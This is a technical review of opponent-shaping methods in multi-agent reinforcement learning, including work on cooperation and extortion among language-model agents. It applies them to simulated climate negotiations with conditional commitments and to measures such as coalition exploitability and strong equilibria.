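Opponent shaping began with LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of two players' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected payoffs. An ordinary policy-gradient learner follows $\nabla_1 V_1$, the effect of its own parameters on its own payoff, as if the other player stood still. A LOLA learner first predicts the other's next step, assuming that the other is an ordinary learner with step size $\eta$:

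$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_2 V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

It then maximises its payoff *after* that step, which for small steps is approximately

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_2 V_1.$$

Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ has a second term. With $\delta$ as the learner's own step size, the update is

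$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2.$$

The factor $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$ measures how player 1's policy redirects player 2's learning, and $\nabla_2 V_1$ measures what player 1 gains from a change in player 2's policy. (Foerster and colleagues ignore that $\nabla_2 V_1$ also depends on $\theta_1$. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores the missing term to make learning more stable.)

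Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, and repeat it for many rounds. Player 2 cooperates with probability $p$. Player 1 answers cooperation with cooperation in the next round with probability $r$, and always answers defection with defection. The average payoffs per round are

$$V_1 = -2 + 2p - rp, \qquad V_2 = -2 - p + 2rp.$$

Player 1's ordinary gradient for $r$ is $-p$, so player 1 learns to stop reciprocating. Player 2's gradient is $2r-1$, so player 2 also learns to defect once $r$ falls below one half. LOLA adds $2\eta(2-r)$ to player 1's gradient. If $p$ and $r$ are both 0.5, player 1's total gradient is $-0.5+3\eta$, so player 1 learns to reciprocate more if $\eta$ is above one sixth. Player 2 then learns to cooperate.

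If the players meet only once and can't make commitments, the extra term vanishes. Defecting is better for player 2 by the same amount whatever player 1 does, so player 1 can't redirect player 2's learning. The same is true of the two-country climate game without commitments. Shaping requires one player's behaviour to depend on the other's, which repetition or conditional commitments can make possible.

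### LOLA against an ordinary policy gradient

Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection. LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and 81% of them played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. When the learners estimated the gradients from play with an actor-critic method, LOLA averaged −1.17 and ordinary learners still averaged −1.98.

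Another set of runs paired the two types with each other:

| Pair | Payoff to the first | Payoff to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A learner therefore does better by switching to LOLA, whichever type of learner it faces. A more elaborate version, which models the other player as a LOLA learner, gained nothing from doing so and earned −1.17 against a LOLA learner.

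The method requires the other player's payoffs and parameters, or estimates of those parameters. When LOLA learners had to estimate the parameters from observed moves, they cooperated less. In the Coin Game, two agents move on a grid and harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to the parameters, compared with about 60% when they used estimates. The latter is not far above the 50% expected from collecting coins regardless of colour. The formula extends to any number of players, but the experiments had only two.

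LOLA also assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. Later methods vary what the learner predicts. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) derives a general formula with a direct term and a shaping term. The formula can model changes in the other player's beliefs instead of its network parameters.

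### Would one step of foresight have helped the two countries?

The simplified climate game, in which each country offers a rate of either 0.4 or 0.6 on matching terms, allows a quick check. Suppose both countries offer 0.6 with probability $q$. An ordinary learner's gradient is $0.042q-0.015$, which is negative when $q$ is below about 0.36. A change in the other country's probability affects a country's payoff at the same rate, and the cross effect is 0.042. LOLA's update is therefore proportional to

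$$(0.042q-0.015)(1+0.042\eta).$$

The second factor is always positive, so one step of foresight makes the countries move faster but in the same direction. As long as a country mostly offers 0.4, it loses when the other switches to 0.6, because their offers no longer match, so it has no reason to move the other towards 0.6. If the countries start from unequal points, a strong enough correction can change where they end up. This may partly explain why Shcherbinin and colleagues' opponent-aware learners reached the better equilibrium of the stag hunt more often.

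A country can gain in the long run by offering more. If it always offers 0.6 while the other sticks to 0.4, it loses 0.015 per period, but the other would gain 0.027 per period by switching to 0.6. Once they agree on 0.6, each gains 0.012 per period over the old deal. If the other country takes 100 periods to switch, the first recovers its losses after another 125. With two offers per country, it needn't lose anything while it waits. The team's proposal therefore makes sense in the long run, but an agent has to anticipate many learning steps, not just the next one.

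### Longer horizons and mixed company

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents with such a horizon. Their agent plays a long series of episodes against a partner that updates its policy after each one. The agent remembers the whole series and learns from all of its rewards, including those that come after the partner has changed. It doesn't need the partner's parameters or the second derivatives that LOLA uses. The partner learns from many parallel games at once, so a single action barely affects its update. The method therefore adds up these small effects instead of averaging them away.

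In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to *extort* ordinary learners. They made cooperation barely worthwhile for those learners and kept most of the gain themselves. In the earlier example, if player 1 reciprocates only slightly more than half the time, player 2 still learns to always cooperate. Player 2 then gets barely more than −2, while player 1 gets about −0.5, which is better than the −1 from mutual cooperation.

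When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated. But agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents from the start never stopped defecting against each other. They needed a mixed group to reach cooperation, because ordinary learners gave them an incentive to stop defecting and other learning-aware agents gave them an incentive to stop extorting. The same pattern appeared in a two-player version of the river-cleaning game.

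Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain LOLA's success. When two LOLA learners predict only a few steps ahead, each acts as if it can influence the other only a little, and they cooperate. When they predict many steps, such as 20, each tries to extort the other and both earn less.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents without the special update rule. They used plain A2C, the method from the 2023 experiment, and a new method that plans with a learned model of the game. Each agent had a recurrent network that could remember the whole 100-round episode. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learner and half against players with fixed, randomly drawn rules for responding to the previous round. It had to work out from the other player's moves which kind of player it faced.

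Both methods converged to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, on average over ten random seeds. The learners defected if the researchers revealed the partner's identity or removed the fixed players. Weis and colleagues attribute the difference to *in-context* adaptation, in which an agent changes its behaviour during an episode while its network parameters stay the same. In their account, varied partners force the agent to adapt, which makes it open to extortion, and mutual extortion then turns into cooperation as before.

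So A2C can learn to cooperate, though not always, if it has enough memory and varied co-players. When Weis and colleagues started two A2C agents from extortionate policies, the agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some runs later collapsed into defection. They also searched for good training settings for each A2C experiment, and the 2023 entry doesn't report a similar search.

A third approach is to learn the update rule. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to produce an agent's policy updates from its own payoffs and the moves it has seen. Against an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds and its partner in 93%. When the agent played its final policy from the start, the partner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so the gradual change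 in policy led the partner to cooperate. Two copies of the agent cooperated in 93% of rounds over their whole training and in almost all rounds by the end.

The agent had the best average score across five two-player games. In the Coin Game, however, its learned rule amounted to an ordinary policy gradient and did no shaping. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) also aims for reciprocity from an agent's own reward alone, using a model that predicts how the other player will respond to each action.

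### Language models that shape and adapt

Language models start with human-like habits of cooperation, but ordinary reinforcement learning can remove them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found this in several model families in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They then trained a model with seven billion parameters using *Advantage Alignment*, which avoids LOLA's expensive derivatives. Let $A_i(t)$ be how much better than expected player $i$ fares after the actions at time $t$. Player 1's update replaces $A_1(t)$ with

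$$A_1(t) + \beta\gamma\,A_2(t)\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_1(k),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts the past and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If player 1 has recently done well, the update favours actions that help player 2. If it has done badly, the update favours actions that hurt player 2.

The method led to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in two bargaining games, one of which let the players exchange messages. All three games had two players. On the scale used for the climate game, where 0% is the selfish outcome and 100% the best joint one, the models averaged roughly 60% in each bargaining game, including the two of eight training runs in which they became greedy. When Piche and colleagues trained a new learner to exploit the finished models, it learned to cooperate with them instead. A similar learner did exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this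 training. During training, however, each agent needs to know how well the other is doing.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, gave one small language model the longer horizon. It updated only after five episodes of 20 rounds, while its partner updated after each episode. The average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
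|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The stag hunt most resembles the countries' problem at 0.4. Without a shaper, 90% of the runs settled on the worse equilibrium, but every run reached the better one when a single far-sighted agent acted as the shaper.

Shaping works only on partners that adapt. Huynh and Nguyen-Lam (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five production language models in a game where six players had to fill a shared pool over ten rounds or risk losing what they had left. Four models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even with no risk, when contributing couldn't benefit them. Such agents would be generous partners, but a shaper would have little influence over them.

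### Extortion and the reply to it

The prisoner's dilemma result in the table above is a strong objection to recommending these methods for climate negotiations. The shaper's partner got 0.10, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. An agent built to influence how others learn may use that ability to exploit them.

One reply is that the partner often still gains. LOLA's ordinary partner earned −1.54 instead of −1.99. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), a shaper and its partner collected about 3.0 and 2.0 coins in a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, while two independent learners collected about 1.5 each. But the partner doesn't always gain, as its 0.10 shows.

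Another reply is that equally capable agents fail to extort each other and then learn to cooperate. This has happened under the right training conditions, but Lee and colleagues' tournament includes a counterexample. In Chicken, where both players suffer if neither gives way, two older shaping methods that had trained only against ordinary learners had the lowest scores against their own copies.

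Binding conditional commitments offer better protection, because a country that refuses every deal still gets at least its base-game payoff. In the two-country game, the most an extorter can get is 0.772, which leaves the other with its base-game payoff of 0.721. (A careless learner can still do worse by making offers that demand too little in return.)

But this lopsided deal is in the core, so a test of group stability wouldn't detect the extortion, and the total payoff would hardly show it. If both countries insist on such terms, though, their offers don't match and each gets 0.721.

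### What happens with more than two players

Nearly all of this work involves pairs of players. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested groups of three to five players in four games, including a public goods game in which everyone receives 5 if enough players contribute 3 each. One shaper among ordinary learners generally improved total welfare, but its advantage shrank as the number of players grew.

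Adding more shapers helped in some games and hurt in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When there were more, they exploited the remaining learners too heavily. In the three-player public goods game, two shapers reached a good outcome in which only one of the two contributed. With more players or more shapers, the shapers failed to coordinate.

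### A test with binding offers

None of these studies combines shaping with binding conditional commitments or checks whether a group could gain by changing its strategies together. Zhu and colleagues come closest to combining shaping with such commitments, but their gradients pass through the other agents' current responses, not through how those agents learn.

The two-country game would be a cheap place to try it. Each country would hold up to two offers and play a series of periods in which it can see past offers. The experiment could compare four kinds of training:

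- A2C without commitments, as the control that the 2023 experiment lacked
- A2C with commitments, as in 2023
- LOLA with commitments, using exact gradients, since the payoff formula is known
- A2C with commitments, a memory and a mixed pool, in which half of the partners are learners and half make fixed, randomly drawn conditional offers

Some runs should start without any agreement and others with both countries at 0.4. If the calculation above carries over to the full game, LOLA should stay near 0.4 when both countries start there, while the agents from the mixed pool may leave.

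After training, the researchers would freeze one country's strategy and train a new learner against it, to see whether a single country can gain by deviating. To test joint deviations, they would let one optimiser choose both countries' offers and search for a pair that makes both better off. If both countries offer 0.4, it would find that both do better by offering 0.6. It would find no such improvement on the extorter's deal, so the researchers should also report each country's payoff separately.

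With three countries, two could deviate together while the third keeps its offers. Souly and colleagues already train several shapers as a group. One could search for such a joint deviation by training two countries this way against a frozen third, accepting only changes that benefit both.

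## Commitments in simulated climate negotiations

In the two-country game, each country chooses one number. Learners face a much harder task in RICE-N, the competition's climate model. It builds on RICE, which the economists William Nordhaus and Zili Yang published in 1996. RICE finds regional climate policies by mathematical optimisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that RICE-N replaces the optimiser with a learning agent for each region.

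Every five years, each of the 27 regions decides how much of its output to save, what share of its emissions to cut, how much to import from every other region and what tariffs to charge. Each region therefore chooses more than 50 numbers per period and over a thousand in a century, not counting negotiation. Savings become capital, which raises later output. A region's reward depends on how much its people consume, including imported goods. Accumulated emissions warm the climate, which reduces every region's output. A region that cuts emissions therefore pays for the cut immediately but shares the benefit with 26 others over the following decades.

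### Offers with several parts

In RICE-N, Heitzig and colleagues let an offer cover mitigation, consumption (the share of output not saved) and tariffs on clean imports, with conditions on the global averages of the same variables. In their example, a region makes two offers:

| | The region promises | If the global average is |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | Mitigation of at least 20%, consumption of at least 80%, clean-import tariffs of at most 30% | Mitigation of at least 30%, consumption of at least 70%, clean-import tariffs of at most 40% |
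| Offer 2 | At least 40%, at least 90%, at most 20% | At least 40%, at least 80%, at most 30% |

The tariff promise favours suppliers that mitigate more. If region $i$ promises a "non-tariff" of $x_i$ and region $j$ mitigates at rate $\mu_j$, $i$'s tariff on $j$'s goods can be at most $1 - x_i\mu_j$. With $x_i = 0.7$, a supplier that cuts 90% of its emissions faces a tariff of at most 37%, while one that cuts 20% may face up to 86%.

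The team expected all three variables to fit, at least approximately, the theory's assumption that a promise harms the region that makes it and benefits the others. More consumption may help other regions because it leaves less capital for future production, which lowers emissions.

Conditions on averages, also used in the small game, make it easier to free-ride in a large group. Suppose all 27 regions offer 50% mitigation if the average is at least 40%, and the average weights them equally. Five of them could drop to zero, and the average would still be 40.7%. A single region that drops to zero lowers the average by less than two percentage points, so the threshold has to be very close to the actual average to deter it. In the two-country game, a country that drops from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the average by 15 points. The coarse grid of possible offers, which mattered little there, could therefore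 be a handicap in RICE-N, especially when regions promise different rates and their average falls between two grid values.

### Last place in a strange contest

The team called its RICE-N results "promising but mixed and somewhat inconclusive". It suspected the same problems with the learning algorithm as in the small game, and chose not to use the results as evidence in its policy submission. However, it entered them in the track that ranked protocols only by score. According to *AI For Global Climate Cooperation 2023 Competition Proceedings* (2023), they came last of six with 0.4751, while the winner scored 0.9169. The team's policy proposal came third in its track, and its critique of the model won the third track.

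The low score is weak evidence against conditional commitments, because the scoring didn't match the reward the agents were trained to maximize. It combined an economic index, which measures gross output, with a climate index, which measures warming. In *AI4GCC*, Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023) trained agents for 10,000 episodes without negotiation. The agents' average reward rose from 105 to 165, but the economic index fell from 0.67 to 0.52 and the climate index stayed at 0.43. When the agents were forced to save and mitigate as much as possible, the indices rose to 0.89 and 0.81, but the reward fell to 15. Promises of high consumption may have lowered the conditional commitments entry's score in the same way, since they limit saving and therefore output.

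The winners, Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), write in *AI4GCC* that they submitted essentially untrained agents to exploit a quirk in how RICE-N enforces agreements. The model uses *action masking*, which removes every option that would violate an agreement. In the organisers' bilateral protocol, each region proposes to every other region a mitigation rate for itself and one for the partner. It must then carry out the highest rate that any accepted proposal sets for it.

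About 50 proposals apply to each region. If agents choose randomly among ten mitigation levels and accept half the proposals, each region has more than a 90% chance of having to mitigate at the highest level. Random agents therefore look extremely cooperative, and the protocol scored better after one episode of training than after extensive training.

Renting and colleagues also found that tariffs didn't work as intended. Even when all other regions charged one region the highest tariffs, its reward didn't change, while the regions charging them lost up to 6.5% of theirs. A promise to lower tariffs therefore offered the other side no benefit and required no sacrifice from the region making it, which violates the assumption behind the tariff part of the conditional offers.

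Warming hardly influenced the agents either. Without mitigation, it reduced output by about 8.5%. Extending the simulation to 200 and 300 years raised the loss to about 13% and 22%, but agents trained without a protocol still didn't mitigate more. Because agents mitigate so little without a protocol, any protocol that forces regions to mitigate will reduce warming, whether or not the agents have learned to cooperate.

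### Agents that can break their promises

Renting and colleagues object that nobody can remove options from a real government, so a good model should make breaking an agreement unattractive instead. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, tested this approach with four identical agents. Each year from 2016 to 2085 has three stages:

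1. *Proposal*: each agent sends every other agent a promise and a request. Both are effort levels of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. *Evaluation*: each agent accepts or rejects the proposals it has received.
3. *Climate action*: each agent chooses its effort on energy, methane and land use, and how much to invest in protection against climate damage.

The agreements cover only methane. If several apply to an agent, the highest level counts. An agent that falls short incurs a fixed penalty, however large the shortfall. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call agreements with a penalty "binding", but agents can still break them. The agreements are also less conditional than CCFs. An agent can require a promise in return for its own, but if its partner breaks that promise, the agent must still keep its own promise or incur the penalty.

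Each agent is an independent PPO learner with its own policy and recurrent networks. Mitigation costs rise with the square of effort, and damage rises with the fourth power of the temperature change. The last reward includes the expected damage over the next 15 years so that the agents don't ignore damage after the final year.

The climate part comes from Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a neural network to imitate a more detailed climate model. It predicts temperatures to within about 0.0004 °C and makes training more than 100 times faster. (Their training data ended in 2075. The new simulations, including the look-ahead, continue to 2100, so the last decades may be less accurate unless the later team retrained the network.)

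Moll-Elsborg and colleagues compared the learned policies with two fixed ones. Under *equal effort*, all agents make the same effort every year, and under *unilateral deviation*, one of them makes less. The table gives the results for medium climate damage, with ranges over three training runs. Total reward excludes penalties, and accepted effort is the average level in the agreements that apply to an agent.

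| | Total reward | Peak warming | Accepted effort | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | −87.12 | 1.512 °C | – | – |
| No penalty | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.539–1.560 °C | – | – |
| Low penalty | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.470–1.483 °C | 0.11–0.68 | 5–15 of 69 |
| Medium penalty | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.467–1.473 °C | 0.19–0.83 | None |
| High penalty | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.467–1.476 °C | 0–0.32 | None |

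Without a penalty, the agents did worse than under equal effort and divided mitigation unevenly. Individual agents contributed between 13% and 46% of the total, and between 1% and 59% when climate damage was low. With a low or medium penalty, the agents divided mitigation more evenly, did better than under equal effort and reduced peak warming by roughly 0.06–0.09 °C compared with no penalty.

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that agreements without penalties do little against free-riding, that moderate penalties help, and that excessive ones discourage ambitious commitments. The last conclusion has the weakest support. Agents accepted less under the high penalty, but peak warming was almost the same as under the medium one. Total reward under the high penalty ranged from almost as low as with no penalty to about as high as with a low one, so a single poor run out of three could explain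 the difference.

The medium penalty already prevented every violation. In theory, raising it further shouldn't deter an agent that knows it will comply from making commitments, because that agent never incurs the penalty. But learners make mistakes during training, so a high penalty could teach them to avoid agreements before they have learned to keep them. If all four agents propose, accept and act at random, each breaks a commitment in about 53% of years.

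Governments may still face the trade-off between enforcement and participation, because they may be unable to keep a promise. Heitzig and colleagues mention domestic politics and civil unrest as possible reasons. The four agents face no such pressures, so the experiment may reproduce the trade-off for a different reason. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present their model as a proof of concept that supports qualitative statements about mechanisms, not predictions about countries.

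### Did the agents reach an equilibrium?

The study tests stability only with the unilateral-deviation benchmark, which applies to the equal-effort policy. With medium damage, an agent that cuts its effort by about a third raises its own reward from −21.78 to −21.69, while each other agent's reward falls to −21.87. Equal effort is therefore not a Nash equilibrium without enforcement. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues didn't check whether an agent could gain by abandoning the learned policies.

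The reported payoffs show that, without a penalty, none of the medium- or high-damage outcomes was a strong equilibrium, because all four agents could have gained by switching to equal effort together. At medium damage, the best-off agent in any of the three runs earned −21.94, less than the −21.78 that every agent earns under equal effort. At high damage, the best-off agent earned −50.35, compared with −47.71 under equal effort. At low damage, the comparison is inconclusive because the best-off agent earned slightly more than it would have under equal effort.

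The comparison is also inconclusive for the runs with penalties. With a low penalty, every agent did better than under equal effort, but another plan might have been better still for all four agents or for a smaller group of them.

### Why the baseline is usually no negotiation

In the two-country game, a few lines of algebra give the whole core, so the total payoff alone was enough to rule out a strong equilibrium. A large simulation has no such formulas. Finding its core would require knowing how much every group of regions could gain on its own over a century. Even the outcome without any agreement is an equilibrium of a game too complicated to solve by hand.

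Learning algorithms can search for good policies, but they can't prove that no better ones exist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this the loss of the "optimality certificate" that the older RICE model provided. It adds that when researchers in this field report convergence, they usually mean only that training had stopped changing the policies. The 2025 version of *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, whose authors include several of the 2023 critics, compares two protocols against a baseline without negotiation and finds that they lead to less warming and slightly less production. According to the survey, that paper doesn't commit to any equilibrium concept.

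Agents can reach a good result that isn't stable. Jiralerspong and Gidel trained an A2C agent on the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always copied its last move. The agent learned to cooperate whatever had happened before, and both players earned a lot. But a different partner could have defected every time without losing the agent's cooperation. Comparing the result with mutual defection would have shown a large improvement but not this weakness.

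The baseline can also be misleading, because it too comes from learning agents. A protocol may beat it because the protocol supports cooperation, because masking forces the agents to mitigate, or because one set of agents has learned less than the other.

An optimiser could find the highest total welfare in the model, as a second benchmark. One could then calculate what share of the possible gain the agents achieved, as in the small game. But when regions differ, that optimum may be unstable, as in Heitzig's example with three unequal countries.

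In 2023, Jiralerspong and Gidel suggested a more direct check, in which researchers freeze the trained agents and train a replacement for one region, or for a random group of regions, to see whether it can do better. With 27 regions, this check can cover only a tiny sample of the possible groups, but it could cover all 15 groups that Moll-Elsborg and colleagues' four agents can form.

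## Measuring how far learned play is from a strong equilibrium

The usual way to test whether learned strategies are stable is to freeze the trained agents and train a replacement for one of them, as Jiralerspong and Gidel suggested for the climate model. The replacement's extra payoff estimates *exploitability*, the most any one player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Exploitability is zero in a Nash equilibrium.

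### One player against frozen opponents

In a small game, one can calculate the best reply to a fixed set of strategies exactly. Large games have too many possible courses of play for this, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, approximated the best reply by training it with search and reinforcement learning. Their estimate converged to the exact value in small games. In large games, the trained replies exploited even strong agents, including one trained with DeepMind's AlphaZero.

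Training a reply is easier than the original training, because frozen opponents don't adapt. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes such a test for Solly, an agent that learned Liar's Poker by playing against itself. Freezing Solly turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem, which a compact network can solve. In the three-player version, one new agent learns by playing against two frozen copies of Solly.

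A trained reply gives a lower bound on the gain from deviating, since a better reply may exist. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with systems of up to thousands of agents, therefore searches for a reply with three methods, gives each 50,000 practice runs and keeps the best result. A clear gain shows that the strategies are not in equilibrium, but a gain of zero may only mean that the search missed a better reply.

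### A group against everyone else

To test whether a group can improve jointly, one fixes the strategies of all players outside it and lets a single optimiser choose the strategies of all its members. Members that learned separately would face the same difficulty as the original agents. Two A2C learners that started at mitigation rates of 0.4 and searched independently for a joint improvement would just be continuing the 2023 experiment, and their failure would not be evidence that no improvement exists.

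$N$ players can form $2^N - 1$ groups. Testing every group with three methods, at 50,000 practice runs per method, would take about 153 million runs for ten players (1,023 groups) and about 5 trillion for 25 players (33.6 million groups). In a symmetric game, testing one group of each size is enough, but only if all the players have learned the same strategy.

Testing many groups can also produce false positives. Even if no group can gain by deviating, the largest of 1,023 independent, noisy estimates will typically be about three standard errors above zero. The researchers should therefore measure the most profitable deviation again on fresh episodes before they report it.

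### Does every member gain?

A strong equilibrium rules out only group deviations in which every member gains. Training a group to raise its average payoff is simpler, but testing whether the average rises and testing whether every member gains can give different results. The table applies both tests to outcomes from earlier sections, assuming that the players have made step-shaped commitments to each agreement.

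| Outcome | Payoffs | Largest average gain for a group | Largest gain that every member can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries, no agreement | 0.721 and 0.721 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Two countries, both at 0.4 | 0.736 and 0.736 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Two countries, the extorter's deal | 0.721 and 0.772 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Two countries, both at 0.6 | 0.748 and 0.748 | 0 | 0 |
| Token game, one free-rider | 2, 2 and 12 | 2.67 | 0 |

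The extorter's deal and the outcome with one free-rider are both strong equilibria, but they fail the average test. In the token game, the three players could raise their total payoff from 16 to 24 by all contributing, but the free-rider's payoff would drop from 12 to 8. The free-rider would agree only if the other two paid compensation. The average test therefore suits games with payments, such as those in formal contracts, and is too strict for games without them. *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2017) makes the same point with a game whose only Nash equilibrium is Pareto-efficient but has a lower total payoff than another outcome.

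Any deviation that benefits every member of a group also raises the group's average payoff, so the average test can serve as a first screen. Individual payoffs then need checking only for groups that could raise their average.

Gatti and colleagues also show that the test has to allow random deviations. In one of their games, two players get 1 each, and no other pair of actions gives both of them more. But if each randomises equally between two other actions, both do better on average. This complication doesn't arise in the climate game, because costs rise with the square of the mitigation rate, so switching randomly between a high and a low rate costs more than always choosing the average rate.

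The A2C learners in the 2023 experiment had a total payoff of about 1.47, so the two countries could have gained an average of about 0.013 each by moving to 0.6 together. This average gain adds no information beyond the total payoff when there are only two players, but with three or more, checking smaller groups can uncover instability that the total payoff doesn't show.

### The least unstable strategy

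Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, turn the average test into a single number. They define the *coalition exploitability* of a joint strategy $\pi$ as

$$\max_{S}\;\max_{\hat a_S}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[U_i(\hat a_S, a_{-S}) - U_i(a)\big].$$

$S$ denotes the group that deviates, $\hat a_S$ the actions it switches to, $a_{-S}$ the actions the other players still take, and $U_i$ player $i$'s payoff. The joint strategy may be *correlated*, meaning that a shared random signal can coordinate the players' actions.

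The *minimum average-strong equilibrium* (MASE) is the joint strategy with the lowest coalition exploitability. It always exists because coalition exploitability is continuous and the set of joint strategies is closed and bounded. A strong equilibrium may not exist, because a player can belong to several coalitions whose aims no single strategy can satisfy together.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues use, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

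| Joint strategy | Best gain for one player | Best average gain for the pair | Coalition exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A coin toss decides who cooperates and who defects | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The coin toss is the MASE. A player who ignores it and always defects gains 0.2 half the time, and the two players could raise their average payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 by cooperating.

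Despite its name, a MASE need not be an equilibrium. In this game, each player gains 0.1 by switching from the coin toss to always defecting, so self-interested learners would move away from the coin toss. If each player instead commits to cooperating on condition that the other does, mutual cooperation has a coalition exploitability of zero.

Even with commitments, every outcome of a game can have positive coalition exploitability, although the game has many strong equilibria. This happens in Heitzig's example with three unequal countries. The three countries together have nothing to gain on average only at the outcome with the highest total welfare, and country 1 would gain at least 5.5 by leaving that outcome. Researchers who applied this measure to a climate game without payments could therefore mistake a stable agreement for an unstable one.

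### How the algorithm finds it

Liu and colleagues treat the search as a game between a *correlator* and a *deviator*. The correlator chooses what all the players do, trying to minimize what groups can gain by deviating. The deviator chooses a group and a joint deviation, trying to maximize that gain. In each step, both choose whatever would have worked best against the other's past choices, with random noise added to keep them from changing course too often. The average of the correlator's choices approaches a MASE, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

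If each of $N$ players has $A$ actions, the correlator has $A^N$ joint actions to choose from. To avoid listing them all, the algorithm divides the players into overlapping clusters. It finds the best actions within each cluster for every possible choice by the players that cluster shares with its neighbours, and then combines the results.

How much work this saves depends on the game's *treewidth* $w$. Draw a network that links two players whenever both of them influence the same player's payoff. The treewidth is 1 if this network is a tree and $N-1$ if it links everyone to everyone. The running time is proportional to

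$$T \times (\text{number of groups}) \times (\text{number of clusters}) \times A^{w+1}.$$

The exponential dependence on treewidth is unavoidable if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is a common conjecture about how quickly computers can solve logic problems.

Public goods games are close to the worst case for this method. Every contribution affects every player, so the treewidth is $N-1$ and the last factor is $A^N$, the number of joint actions. For 27 regions with ten mitigation levels each, that is $10^{27}$.

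Small games don't need the clusters, because an ordinary linear programme finds the MASE. Measuring the coalition exploitability of strategies that agents have already learned is simpler still. Suppose each of the two countries makes one offer, with its rate and threshold in steps of 0.1, and ignore the final choice of mitigation rate. Each country then has 121 possible offers, which gives 14,641 combinations. Anyone with the trained policies of the 2023 learners could check all of these on a laptop without training replacement policies.

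### Standard learners are easy for groups to exploit

Liu and colleagues compared their method with four standard *no-regret* algorithms, whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. Each player learned separately for 10,000 steps.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard learners converged to mutual defection, with a total payoff of 0.4 instead of the 1.0 from the coin toss. This was expected because mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. The stag hunt is a better test because it has a strong equilibrium. Two stag hunters get 1 each and two hare hunters get 0.5 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. All four standard learners converged to hunting hare, while the new method converged to hunting stag. The coalition exploitability was therefore 0.5 for the standard learners and 0 for the new method.

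The likely reason is the one suggested earlier for the two countries. Against a partner who chooses at random, hunting the hare earns 0.65 and hunting the stag earns 0.55, so learning starts in the wrong direction, toward the hare.

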